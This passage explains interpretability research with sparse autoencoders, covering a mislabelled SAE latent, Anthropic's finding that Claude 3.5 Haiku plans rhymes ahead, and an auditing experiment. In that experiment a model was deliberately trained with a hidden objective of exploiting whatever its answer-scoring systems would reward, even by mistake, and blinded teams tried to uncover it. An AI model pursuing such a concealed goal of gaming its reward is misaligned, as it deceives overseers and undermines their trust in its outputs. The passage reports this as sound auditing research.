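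In one case, an ICA component led them to question the public label of an SAE latent. They had labelled the component "female-centered narrative", but its nearest SAE latent, at a cosine of 0.73, had the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement". They tested the latent on a sentence about a woman who was passionate about books, travel and beauty, and its activation was 99.5. Making the person male lowered this to 77.0, and a sentence about a man who liked cars, football and video games lowered it to 40.75. The public label doesn't explain the first drop. But changing the hobbies had a larger effect than changing the sex, so the new label may not be quite right either.

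Discoveries about a model's own computation are rarer and more interesting. Peng and colleagues cite one by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. Features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, though the team had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit".

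Nobody had fitted the features to predict words that far ahead, so this is much better evidence than a high probing score. But the confirmation isn't fully independent, because the researchers edited the same features that had suggested the idea. A separate test would be to train an ordinary probe, without a sparse dictionary, to predict the rhyme from activations at the end of the first line.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic designed a test with a known answer. They trained a model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed the systems that score its answers would reward, including what they would reward by mistake. Four teams who didn't know about this objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which had no access to the SAEs or the training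 data, did not.

The researchers who trained the model could confirm the teams' conclusions without using an SAE. Searching the training data by meaning later proved a good baseline for finding the objective, so the experiment doesn't show that the teams needed SAEs. It does show that latents can lead people who don't know what they are looking for to a true conclusion about a model.
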